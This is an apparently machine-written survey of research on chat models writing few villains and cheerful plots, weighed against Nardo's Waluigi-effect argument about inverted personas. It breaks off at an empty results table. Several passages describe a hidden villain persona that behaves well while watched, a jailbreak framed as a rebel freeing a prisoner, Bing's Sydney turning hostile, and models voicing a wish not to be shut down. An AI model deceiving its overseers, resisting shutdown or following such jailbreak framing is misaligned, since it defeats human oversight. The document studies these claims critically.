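# Evidence that chat models write too few villains and dark plot turns

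## Chat models, narrative priors and the claim of an inverted persona

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to hold a conversation, nearly always as a helpful assistant. People also use chat models to write fiction. Since 2024, researchers have found that these stories resemble one another and tend to end happily, and that the models play villains less convincingly than heroes.

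The shortage of villains in chat models' stories matters to writers and game designers, and it also bears on an older argument about AI safety. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that a model trained to be good has an evil counterpart that is easy to bring out, partly because models learn from fiction, where good characters are usually paired with bad ones. Someone who accepts this argument would probably expect chat models to write villains readily, but their stories suggest otherwise. How much this counts against Nardo depends on what a model learns from the stories in its training text and on how its developer changes it afterwards.

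### From base model to chat model

Every chat model begins as a text predictor. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the result as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which is the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

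A model at this stage is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, since answers often follow questions on the internet, or it may write more questions if the page looks like an exam. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story continued by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, but David wants the same job, and the passage ends with him writing a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. Nobody instructed the model to write a betrayal. Continuing such a passage plausibly requires some model of what each character wants and knows, and base models get good at this because their training text is full of people who want things.

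Post-training is the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published an open three-stage recipe for it in *Tülu 3*. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same order of stages in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They released a saved copy of the model after every stage, which is why much of the research on where chat models get their habits uses this family.

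Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model still predicts text, as the base model did, but the text is now example answers to prompts, which it learns to imitate. Other models often write those answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) count about 2.3 million examples for the smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers, with two other language models as the only teachers.

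In preference training, a person or a model judges which of two answers is better, and the training makes answers like the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the judges' scores, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and shifts probability from the worse answer in each pair towards the better one. If judges prefer the gentler of two stories even slightly more often, either method will make gentler stories more probable, without any rule about villains.

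The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues named. The model gets a reward only when a check confirms that its answer is right, as with a sum or an instruction to use a certain number of words. A short story has no right answer, so any effect RLVR has on fiction is a by-product. For Olmo 3, the name is not entirely accurate, because Ettinger and colleagues also included general chat in this stage, some of it without checkable answers.

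It would be a mistake to think of each stage as having a fixed effect. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from the saved copies of Olmo 3 and measured how far the answers differed in meaning, over 15 tasks. After SFT, the line of models that reasons first had lost 62% of the base model's variety and the line that answers directly had lost 38%. Preference training took another 4 points from the reasoning line and 23 from the direct one. The methods were the same and the data were different. (Variety here is only a matter of how much answers differ from each other. A model could lose all of it by writing the same villain every time.)

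### Writing as a persona

A chat is still a document that the model continues. Software formats the conversation like a script, with a cue for the assistant, and the model writes the assistant's line. The persona is the character whose words the model is producing at that point. This is usually the helpful assistant, but it can be a pirate or a poisoner if a user asks for one. Marks and colleagues hold that pre-training (the text-prediction phase) teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. They say they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this explains.

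On this picture the choice of character is never quite final. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the chat model is supposed to be thinking of an object. The model does not settle on one at the start. It produces answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, a different object may come out, just as consistent as the last. Characters behave the same way. The text so far fits many possible characters, and the model's next words are a blend of what each of them would say. Nardo gives each character c a weight that depends on the text x so far, roughly in proportion to

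P(c) × P(x | c)

or, in words, how likely such a character was before the text began, times how likely that character would be to produce this text. Stories enter mainly through P(c). The narrative prior is the set of expectations about characters and plots that a model takes from the stories in its training text.

When a user asks a chat model for a story, the assistant persona becomes the author, and its traits may affect what it writes. Marks and colleagues report a sign of this influence from an experiment in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message. The message offered a task chosen by coin toss, with heads for a dice problem and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to finish the user's sentence, which the assistant's preferences should not affect. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards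 the preferred task held across 50 variants, while the base model typically stayed near even odds.

### How a good character is supposed to bring its opposite

Nardo claims that once developers have trained a model to have some desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Nardo calls this the Waluigi effect, after the malicious double of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. A plainer term is inverted persona, meaning a persona with the opposite of the traits that training or a prompt gave the model. Nardo illustrates the claim with a chatbot, Bob, whose prompt makes him a sworn enemy of croissants.

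Nardo's argument treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number attached, such as polite +0.8, racist −0.7 and deceitful −0.2. Defining politeness takes a great deal of information, but putting a plus or a minus in front of it takes hardly any. So the training that located a polite, honest assistant has already supplied most of the information needed to locate a rude, dishonest one. Nardo expresses this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. The program for a villain is much shorter when the hero is already given (K(villain | hero) is much smaller than K(villain)).

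Nardo then adds that program length is probably the wrong measure of simplicity, and that one based on the model's own prior over characters would be closer to what happens inside the network. This amendment is significant because a short description makes a character easy to ask for but not necessarily likely to appear unasked. If simplicity is measured by the prior, this step of the argument depends on how such characters appear in the training text.

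Stories give their heroes antagonists so regularly that, as Nardo remarks, it is easier to list the plots without one. *101 Dalmatians* first introduces Roger and Anita, who love dogs and want a family. Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur, arrives thirteen minutes into the film. Anyone who has met the heroes could have guessed roughly what she would be like by reversing their traits, and a model trained on many stories can make the same guess. Nardo makes a related point about rules. A novel that opens with Bob declaring that croissants are terrible reads like the start of a dystopia, which suggests that Bob will have joined an uprising by the last chapter. Outside fiction, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is decent evidence that somebody there discusses them.

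Cruella and Bob are different cases, though. Cruella is somebody else. Bob's opposite is Bob.

Most of the weight falls on a step about pretence. A villain in hiding can act like a hero for as long as it suits him, while a hero does not act like a villain. In terms of the weights above, the odds that the speaker is a villain change with each new line by the factor

P(line | hidden villain) / P(line | hero)

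For a polite line the factor is close to 1, since either character might say it. For a cruel or rebellious line the denominator is close to zero, so the factor is enormous and the hero's share of the blend drops to almost nothing. No line shifts the blend as strongly towards the hero, because a hidden villain might say anything a hero would. Nardo links this to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence per line that separates one source of text from another. That evidence can be unlimited when the villain is speaking freely, but it is small when the hero is speaking.

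Nardo then conjectures that inverted personas are attractor states, conditions that a system falls into and does not leave, so that a long enough conversation ends with the chatbot playing the villain. The evidence in early 2023 came mostly from published transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which turned hostile and, on Nardo's reading, never turned friendly again. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, also seemed to fit. Nardo suggested creating one by writing to the chatbot as a rebel would write to a prisoner he has come to free. Readers disputed the arithmetic behind the drift toward villainy almost at once, and Nardo conceded that the drift is not inevitable.

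Nardo expected that more training with RLHF would not fix this, because RLHF rewards good answers and a hidden villain gives good answers while the raters are watching. The villain scores as well as the hero, so training doesn't remove it. Nardo also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down, more often as they grew larger and received more RLHF, and a remark by the pseudonymous writer Janus that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into attractor states. The post concludes that RLHF is "irreparably inadequate" and probably makes a catastrophe more likely. A few transcripts, one set of experiments and an analogy with spy fiction are weak support for such strong conclusions.

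Still, the idea has lasted. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect as an observed phenomenon and works out a formal mechanism for it. Marks and colleagues describe a related danger, that a sincere assistant might be in a story whose plot leads it to cause harm, as in *Breaking Bad*, where a decent man becomes corrupt, or *The Manchurian Candidate*, where a sleeper agent does not know what he is.

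### Three quantities inside the narrative prior

People who say that models have learned from fiction to expect villains could be referring to any of three measures. The villain share is the fraction of characters who are villains. The pairing rate is how often a story with a hero also has a villain. The turn rate is how often a character the story has shown as good turns out to be bad, whether he was hiding it or became bad during the story.

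These can diverge completely. For example, one library might hold fairy tales, each about a good girl and a wolf who is wicked from his first line. Another might hold country-house mysteries, each with ten agreeable guests, one of whom commits a murder and another of whom solves it.

| Quantity | Fairy tales | Mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Villain share | 50% | 10% |
| Pairing rate | 100% | 100% |
| Turn rate | 0% | 10% |

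The fairy tales have five times as many villains per character as the mysteries, but training on them would give a model no evidence that a polite speaker might be a villain. Training on the mysteries would give it some evidence that any character might be one.

The drift towards the villain depends on the turn rate, as do the example of Bob's secret taste for croissants and the *Breaking Bad* version of the worry. For the drift, the relevant starting weight is that of a villain who has so far looked good, because an open villain like the wolf drops out of the blend at the first courteous sentence. The drift also requires villains to reform less often than heroes fall, or conversations would move back towards the hero.

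The *101 Dalmatians* step depends on the pairing rate. A high rate would raise the probability the model assigns to a villain appearing somewhere, but it doesn't determine whether the villain is the assistant, the user, or someone they are talking about. Only a turn rate well above zero would support the inference that the villain is the assistant.

The original sign-flipping argument claims that an inverted persona is easy to request. It requires only a modest share of villains in the training text, enough for the model to have learned what cruel and dishonest people sound like. A larger share adds little support for the claim.

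### Why scarce villains look like counterevidence

If chat models had absorbed a strong pull towards villains, it should show in their fiction, where a murderer harms nobody and readers would welcome one. Yet their stories are cheerful and their villains are weak. On the face of it, a model with an evil counterpart just under the surface should write darker plots and more convincing villains.

One explanation is that base models learned a strong narrative prior, including villains, and post-training suppressed it. This is a real possibility because Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found that conflict was plentiful in a base model's continuations and much scarcer after post-training, though their data show where the change happens and not why. If suppression is the right explanation, base models should write villains freely, villains should become rarer at identifiable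 stages of training, and a small intervention might bring them back. The missing villains would then be poor evidence against an inverted persona, since Nardo described more or less this, a villain that training has taught to keep quiet.

A rival explanation is that the pull towards the villain was never strong. Most heroes in fiction stay heroes, and one reader of Nardo's post pointed to fiction's "prevailing wind in favor of happy endings". A model that learned these patterns would seldom expect a good character to turn bad, even before post-training. In that case, base models should also write few such turns, and the claim that chat models drift towards the villain would lack a premise, though an inverted persona might still be easy to prompt.

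The low share of villains and the low rate of dark plot turns could have different causes. Post-training could have sharply reduced the share of villains in a model that already wrote few dark turns before it.

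## Plot, mood and suspense in stories by chat models

Most research on chat models' fiction measures plots and moods rather than villains. Plots and moods are only loosely connected to villains, since a story can end in ruin without a villain, and a story that has one usually ends with his defeat. Plots are a better guide to how often a trusted character proves false, because things then generally go wrong late in the story, when the reader does not expect it.

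### Happy arcs

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected the Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorised, and changed the names in the titles and opening situations. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis from each film's disguised title, opening and genre. Sixteen annotators, who had studied English or had experience of analysing stories, read 440 of the 1,638 film and GPT-4 synopses, with three annotators for each. The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

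The annotators gave each synopsis one of seven story arcs, which describe how the main character's fortune rises and falls. The scheme goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Nearly a quarter of the films followed one of two unhappy arcs, compared with 3% of GPT-4's plots. In "Riches to Rags", which accounted for 14.6% of the films and 1.3% of GPT-4's plots, the character's fortune falls steadily. In "Oedipus", which accounted for 9.3% and 1.7%, it falls, recovers and falls again. "Rags to Riches", a steady rise, was more common in GPT-4's plots (13.0%) than in the films (4.4%).

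More than half of GPT-4's plots were "Man in a Hole" stories, in which a comfortable character gets into trouble and then out of it. This is also the most common arc in the human-written films, but GPT-4 used it even more often.

The annotators also marked five turning points in each synopsis: the opportunity that starts the story, the change of plans that sets the goal, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. GPT-4 placed the first three at about the same points as in the films, but it placed the setback and the climax earlier and usually dealt with both quickly.

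To measure mood, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the main character's feelings in every sentence with three adjectives. They then used a published word list to score the adjectives for valence (how positive an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). GPT-4's plots had higher valence and lower arousal than the films, and both gaps widened from the middle of the story to the end. A weakness of this method is that GPT-4 had written half of the stories it was describing. The story arcs, which people labelled, are consistent with this result.

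Tian and colleagues mention RLHF as a possible cause. They also suspected that GPT-4 wrote poor plots because it understood plots poorly, and they found that it located turning points correctly 25% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Poor understanding may explain the bad pacing, but it explains the cheerfulness less convincingly, because a model that merely handled plots badly should write some stories that are too dark as well as some that are too cheerful.

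A later experiment tested what chat models choose to put in a story, without having them write one. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed six commercial chat models a list of 200 possible story features, in random order, and had them choose 20. Among the features that concerned a change of direction in the plot, the models chose the positive ones about twice as often as the make-up of the list would predict. The models apparently leaned towards good outcomes at the planning stage, but it is uncertain how far these choices would affect finished stories.

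Chat models' science fiction also leans positive. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, had four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families write about 250 stories each. They linked two characters if both appeared in the same short stretch of text, and a sentiment classifier marked each link +1 or −1 according to the tone of the stretches the pair shared. The average link was −0.06 in the human stories and between 0.24 and 0.66 in the models' stories. About 47% of the links in an average human story were positive, compared with about 83% in one by GPT-4o. In human stories, two characters who both had unhappy scenes with a third were also more likely to have unhappy scenes with each other than in the models' stories.

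This measure reflects the scene more than any enmity between the characters. Two devoted friends in a shipwreck would get a negative link, and a charming murderer at a dinner party would get a positive one. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright, and a rule excluding small or sparse networks removed a third of them. Still, the difference is large, and all four models differed from the human stories in the same direction.

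### Asking for a darker plot

GPT-4 seldom wrote an unhappy plot when it wasn't given an arc to follow, but this doesn't show that it couldn't. Tian and colleagues also requested particular arcs, specifying the number of rises and falls and the hero's situation at the beginning and end. GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average.

| Requested arc | Shape | Ending | Arc delivered |
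|---|---|---|---|
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | good | 33% |
| Riches to Rags | steady fall | bad | 33% |
| Double Man in a Hole | two falls, two recoveries | good | 54% |
| Rags to Riches | steady rise | good | 57% |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | bad | 64% |
| Icarus | rise, fall | bad | 67% |
| Man in a Hole | fall, rise | good | 71% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models struggle with negative plots, humble beginnings and complicated arcs, but their figures give little support to the claim about negative plots. The three arcs that end badly have an average success rate of 55%, and the four that end well average 54%. The success rate was low for Riches to Rags, but also for Cinderella, which ends in triumph. Complexity doesn't explain the pattern either, since Riches to Rags is a steady decline and Oedipus, which has two reversals, succeeded almost twice as often. One guess is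 that GPT-4 will write a catastrophe as long as something good happens along the way, which a steady decline doesn't allow. Tian and colleagues give the percentages without the number of stories behind them, so some of the differences may be noise.

GPT-4 wrote an Oedipus plot 1.7% of the time by default, but it succeeded 64% of the time when asked for one. The shortage of such plots was therefore mostly due to what GPT-4 wrote by default. This is consistent with either explanation of the missing villains, suppression or a tendency that was always weak, because a model can be able to write a kind of plot and still rarely produce it unasked.

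Annotators judged sets of stories that GPT-4 wrote to specified arcs more varied than sets it wrote from an ordinary outline in 68% of comparisons, and less varied in 23%. They did not know how GPT-4 had been prompted. One annotator complained that in the ordinary stories the writers were "unwilling to put characters in real risk" and let people settle conflicts by talking. Another praised a story written to a specified arc in which a man follows a woman in white through a burning manor. He believes she is leading him to safety, and realises in his last moments that she is leading him to his death. This is the kind of event that the turn rate counts, and GPT-4 could evidently produce one.

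GPT-4 wrote much more suspenseful stories when it had to plan the turning points. In one version, it wrote an outline and expanded it into a story. In another, the outline had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, each of which was defined for it. In a third, GPT-4 had to use a human-written setback and climax. Annotators ranked the plain version least suspenseful 82% of the time and the version with GPT-4's own turning points 9% of the time. The human-written turning points did no better overall than GPT-4's own, partly because they fit awkwardly into the surrounding plot. GPT-4 seems to have been able to invent a serious setback as long as the prompt made it plan one.

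The fall from 82% to 9% comes from annotators ranking GPT-4's stories against each other, with one plain version and two improved ones. It shows that planning helped, but it doesn't measure how close the improved stories came to the films.

### Moral ambiguity and surprise

By 2026, researchers could test much stronger models on stories of ordinary magazine length. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies and used a model to work out a writing prompt from each. Five chat models then wrote stories from the same prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Together, the 61,608 human and model stories averaged almost 4,800 words.

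Another model, GPT-5.1, compared a sample of the stories and proposed questions whose answers differed between sources, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Two people checked 240 of its answers and mostly agreed with them. A classifier that used the answers to all but the style questions distinguished human from model stories with a score of 93 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Rewriting the clichés and purple prose in a sample of Gemini's stories hardly lowered the score.

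Two of the differences are relevant to dark turns. Human writers presented the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent in 59% of their stories, and the models did so in 38%. The comparison doesn't show how many of the other protagonists were clearly good and how many clearly bad, but chat models probably don't write large numbers of wicked protagonists. Human stories also averaged 3.28, against 2.95 for the models' stories, on a 1-to-5 scale of how far a revelation makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes. That difference is small, and although a hidden villain is a standard way to score high on this scale, other revelations, such as a hidden inheritance, can do so too.

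Other differences suggest why the models' stories had less conflict. The models resolved the main chain of events through a character's inner understanding or acceptance in 47% of stories, compared with 27% for human authors, and a plot resolved this way doesn't need much of an antagonist. Their narrators commented openly on the theme in 77% of stories, against 52% for human authors, and 79% of their stories had no subplots, against 57%.

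Russell and colleagues list the 30 core features on which human and model stories differ most, and happy endings are not among them. Newer models may write fewer happy endings than GPT-4 did, or the selection rules may have left the feature out, since they excluded any feature on which the five models differed much from one another. The models did differ in some respects. Gemini's settings were bleak and oppressive in 88% of its stories, though it also wrote the tidiest endings. Events escalated least in Claude's stories. GPT-5.4 subverted the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other four models. The claim that chat models write cheerful stories is probably too simple for this generation of models, at least with regard to atmosphere.

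Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, compared the protagonists of 200 stories from a Reddit forum with those of 4,400 stories by eight models, all small or fairly old. A classifier labelled each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, such as complex or simple, and transparent or opaque. The typical human and model protagonists differed most plainly in closure, as most human stories left something about the character unresolved and most model stories settled everything. The models' protagonists also changed more over the story, often from sadness to joy. Larger models wrote much the same kinds of protagonist as smaller ones.

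Opaque protagonists, whose thoughts and motives stay hidden, were rare in both groups. This deserves some weight, because a protagonist with a concealed evil side would normally have to be opaque for most of the story. Amateur authors on Reddit do not write many of those either. (The study looked only at protagonists, who are the characters least likely to be villains, so it has no bearing on the villain share.)

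### Suspense

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, treat suspense as the difficulty of guessing the ending. Their procedure stops a story after each sentence, from a tenth of the way through until almost the end, and a model writes 100 possible endings from the text so far. A second model checks which of them match what actually happens. The score at sentence i is

no-rate(i) = (endings that fail to match) / 100

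and the score of a story is the average over all the stopping points. If 85 of the 100 guesses are wrong, the no-rate is 0.85. In a story by John Updike about a man who walks a woman home through the snow, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong with nine-tenths of the text revealed.

The researchers applied this to fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten top-ranked models on a popular creative-writing benchmark. The last column gives the general quality scores assigned by the chat model that judged the benchmark.

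| Stories | No-rate, whole story | No-rate, last fifth | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 79 |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateurs) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 61 |
| StoryStar (unselected amateurs) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 46 |
| Leading chat models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81–84 |

The model stories were the easiest to guess, especially near the end. They also lost tension quickly. After a local peak in the no-rate, *The New Yorker*'s stories kept 52% of the peak value over the next few sentences, while the models' stories kept 23%. This fits the early climaxes that annotators found in GPT-4's film plots. The automatic judge scored the model stories above *The New Yorker*'s, and none of its 22 criteria directly assessed tension.

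However, the guesser was itself a chat model, Qwen3-32B, which could explain part of the gap. If chat models tend to think of the same endings, one will guess another's ending more easily than a human author's, even where a human reader would find both stories equally open. Sui and colleagues asked five experts to rate six stories for tension, and the ratings rose with the no-rate (a rank correlation of 0.66). But a model had written all six stories, so this check cannot rule out that explanation.

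An unpredictable story isn't necessarily dark. An unexpected rescue would score as high on the measure as an unexpected betrayal.

Better planning helped here too. Sui and colleagues built a system that plans a new story in detail around the structure of a professional one, including what to withhold from the reader and for how long, before writing it. The system closed about half of the gap between model-written stories and those in *The New Yorker*.

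Simply asking for suspense seems to do less. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) gave the opening of a human story to GPT-5.5, the most recent model in any of these experiments. They let it continue the story segment by segment and measured how much the suspense in its continuation differed from that in the original. Adding an example of a human story to the prompt reduced the difference by less than 5% in the few cases where it helped. Explicit instructions and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

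They had more success with a second, smaller model that they trained to predict how suspense rises and falls in human stories. The smaller model set a target for the next segment, GPT-5.5 wrote six versions, and a program kept the one nearest the target. This cut the error by 12% to 35% across suspense stories and stand-up comedy, with two models tested as writers.

This does not contradict the large effect of planning in the GPT-4 experiment, because the two outcomes are different. The GPT-4 annotators chose the most suspenseful of three versions, while Li, Kapadia and colleagues rewarded a match with a human author's rhythm, including slack passages. Their comedy material illustrates why matching that rhythm is harder. Without help, a model put a punchline in almost every segment, where a comedian would use some segments to set up the next joke. A model that made every scene tense when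 asked for suspense would fail in the same way.

### The same story again

If a chat model's first story has no dark turn, a user can ask for another, but how much this helps depends on how different the next one is. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Each model wrote two stories for each prompt.

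Judges read a reference story and chose which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. When a model wrote the reference, and a human and a different model wrote the other two, human judges chose the model's story 91% of the time. When a human wrote the reference, they also tended to choose the model's story over the other human story, but there were only 11 such comparisons.

For the full set, the researchers had GPT-5 break each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and compared the results numerically. Stories by the same model were usually the closest match to each other, with rates of 80% to 90% for nearly all the larger models, compared with 31% for two human stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the best models converge on a kind of average story, which resembles any given human story fairly well because it is in the middle of them all. If so, rare plots would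 disappear first. A betrayal by the narrator, for example, is far from the average story even if a fair number of human authors write one.

The first of two common remedies they tried was negative prompting, in which each model was given all the stories that the models in its group had already written and had to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but model stories in general remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

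The second was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most probable one, and at a temperature of 1 it draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1 on three saved copies of the smaller Olmo 3 model. The copy from after SFT became clearly more varied, and its similarity to itself fell from 99% to 77%. The copies from after preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed, probably because they put almost all the probability on a few continuations, so sampling at a temperature of 1 still returns the same ones. They did not raise the temperature of the large commercial models or go above 1, so the result does not show that raising the temperature never helps.

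Requests for specific arcs succeeded, while negative prompting failed. A model told to write something different may well change the names and setting but keep the plot. An instruction to end in ruin after a brief recovery is harder to satisfy with surface changes. The two studies used different models and measures, but a writer who wants a darker story would do better to specify the dark plot turns than to ask for variety.

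### Readers who like the stories, and the choice of human baseline

In some studies, readers rated models' stories as highly as human ones, or higher. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave human and model stories similar scores on 11 aspects of creativity. The only two significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the models. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) cites a comparison by Sears and Weisberg in which readers found AI stories more absorbing than human ones. Its own analysis found that models open their stories with atmosphere while human authors open with action, and it suggests that human raters may reward atmospheric prose.

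These ratings are compatible with the plot counts, because people may enjoy stories that turn out well. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each of ten winning entries in a flash-fiction competition. Raters who did not know the origin of the stories found GPT-4o's more kitschy, even when they liked them better. Professional writers tend to be more critical. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with writers, summarises earlier complaints about clichés, missing subtext and moralistic, predictable endings. It also cites an experiment in which models with extra training on a particular author's work imitated that author well enough to satisfy expert judges in blind tests. The complaints may therefore apply more to ordinary chat models than to the underlying technology.

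The size of the gap also depends on which human writers the models are compared with. In the suspense figures, the models trail *The New Yorker* by 0.135 over the whole story and the unselected amateurs by 0.026. Depending on the comparison, a reader could conclude that chat models fail seriously or that they are slightly more predictable than hobbyists. The difference near the end of the story is more robust, at 0.39 against *The New Yorker* and between 0.10 and 0.16 against the amateurs.

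Selection also makes the comparison harder. Editors chose the anthology stories, studios chose the films, and the Reddit stories in the similarity study had at least 100 votes each. The models' stories were mostly first drafts that nobody chose. Editors and voters probably favour unusual stories, so some of the gap between human and model fiction would remain even if people and models wrote equally varied first drafts. The prompts in *StoryScope* add to this problem because a model derived them from finished human stories. A short prompt keeps the premise but leaves out much of what the author did with it, possibly including the twist.

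Old and new fiction may also differ in how dark they are, which affects the comparison with Project Gutenberg. Film synopses compress two hours of events into a page, which leaves mostly the plot reversals. These differences could easily explain a gap of a third of a point on a five-point scale, but they seem unlikely to explain a drop from 24% to 3% in two unhappy arcs.

None of these baselines is quite right for the argument about inverted personas, which depends on how chat models' stories compare with all the stories in the training text, including the many that no editor would have accepted. Chat models' stories could have fewer betrayals than those in *The New Yorker* and still have about as many as the average story the models learned from. A base model's continuations are the nearest practical substitute for the training stories.

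## How well chat models play villains

Most of the plot studies measured what chat models write when they are free to choose what happens. In a role-playing test, the tester chooses the character, and a judge rates character fidelity, which is how closely the model's words and actions match the traits in the character's description. A model that rarely invents villains could still play them well, just as GPT-4 rarely wrote unhappy plots by default but followed requests for them about as often as requests for happy ones.

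### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

The main test of villain role-play is Moral RolePlay, which Yi, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). Its scenes come from CoSER, a collection drawn from novels that covers 771 books and 17,966 characters, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026).

Yi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label a large part of this collection. Gemini rated how much background each scene supplied, and the researchers dropped the scenes with the least. Gemini also gave each character one or more traits from a fixed list, such as "loyal" or "manipulative", and one of four moral levels.

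| Level | Description | Share of full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic | 23.6% |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% |
| 3. Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, but not necessarily malicious | 27.5% |
| 4. Villains | Actively seek to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% |

Villains make up 2.6% of the full dataset's 54,591 portrayals, or about 1,400. This is the closest available figure to a villain share for published novels, and it is surprisingly low. But it depends heavily on which characters count as villains. Level 3 includes manipulative people whom many readers would call villains, and counting them too would raise the share to 30%. Yi and colleagues report no human check of Gemini's labels.

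Gemini labelled portrayals in particular scenes, so a villain who is absent from most of the book counts for little, and a traitor may count as good until the scene that exposes him. The 2.6% therefore does not measure the turn rate, on which the argument for a drift towards the villain depends.

A random sample would have contained very few villains, so the researchers built a balanced test set of 800 characters, with 200 from each level. The characters come from 325 scenes, so many scenes supply two or more. One villain is Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king in George R. R. Martin's novels. In his scene, his procession passes through a starving and increasingly hostile crowd.

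In the prompt, Yi and colleagues tell the model that it is "an expert actor" and must keep everything it writes in the character's persona and tone. They then give it a profile of the character and a description of the scene. They chose the acting frame to distinguish a poor performance from a refusal to take part, though they do not report how often models refused.

### How the judge scores a performance

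A second language model acts as judge. It lists every point at which the performance departs from the character's profile and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term is a small bonus for long performances, which offer more chances to go wrong.

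One scene pairs two villains from a fantasy novel. Maeve, an ancient queen skilled at manipulation, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the novel she tries to seduce him, using magic to take the forms of two other women, and he turns her down.

When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene, with its reasoning mode on, Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool and he threatened to send her back in pieces. The judge took 5 points off Maeve for giving away the location of a key, since a manipulator would not part with it so cheaply, and 3 points for snarling. Yi and colleagues do not say how many turns she had. With an assumed five turns, her score would be

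5 − (0.5 × 8) − (0.1 × 5) + (0.15 × 5) = 1.25

GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote a quieter scene in which Maeve smiles, hints at memories of home and probes for weakness. The judge made one deduction of 4 from her part, which over five turns would give

5 − (0.5 × 4) − (0.1 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.35

The second Maeve does sound better. The judge marked her down only for impersonating Erawan's brother, as reckless and slightly out of character, but Maeve also impersonates people in the original version of this scene. That doubtful deduction lowered her score by 2.4 points, from 5.75 (the bonus has no cap).

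By comparison, the average gap between moral paragons and villains is 0.59, roughly one extra point of deduction per performance, or one more minor slip. Averaging over 200 characters removes much of the random error in the judge's decisions, but it would not remove a consistent bias. The length bonus could also matter, because it alone would produce the whole gap if villains spoke four fewer turns than heroes on average. Yi and colleagues do not give the number of turns at each level.

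### The drop at egoists

Yi and colleagues tested 18 entries, a few of which were the same model with reasoning on and off. All the models date from 2025 or slightly earlier. The table shows the average and a selection of individual results.

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains | Drop from paragons to villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
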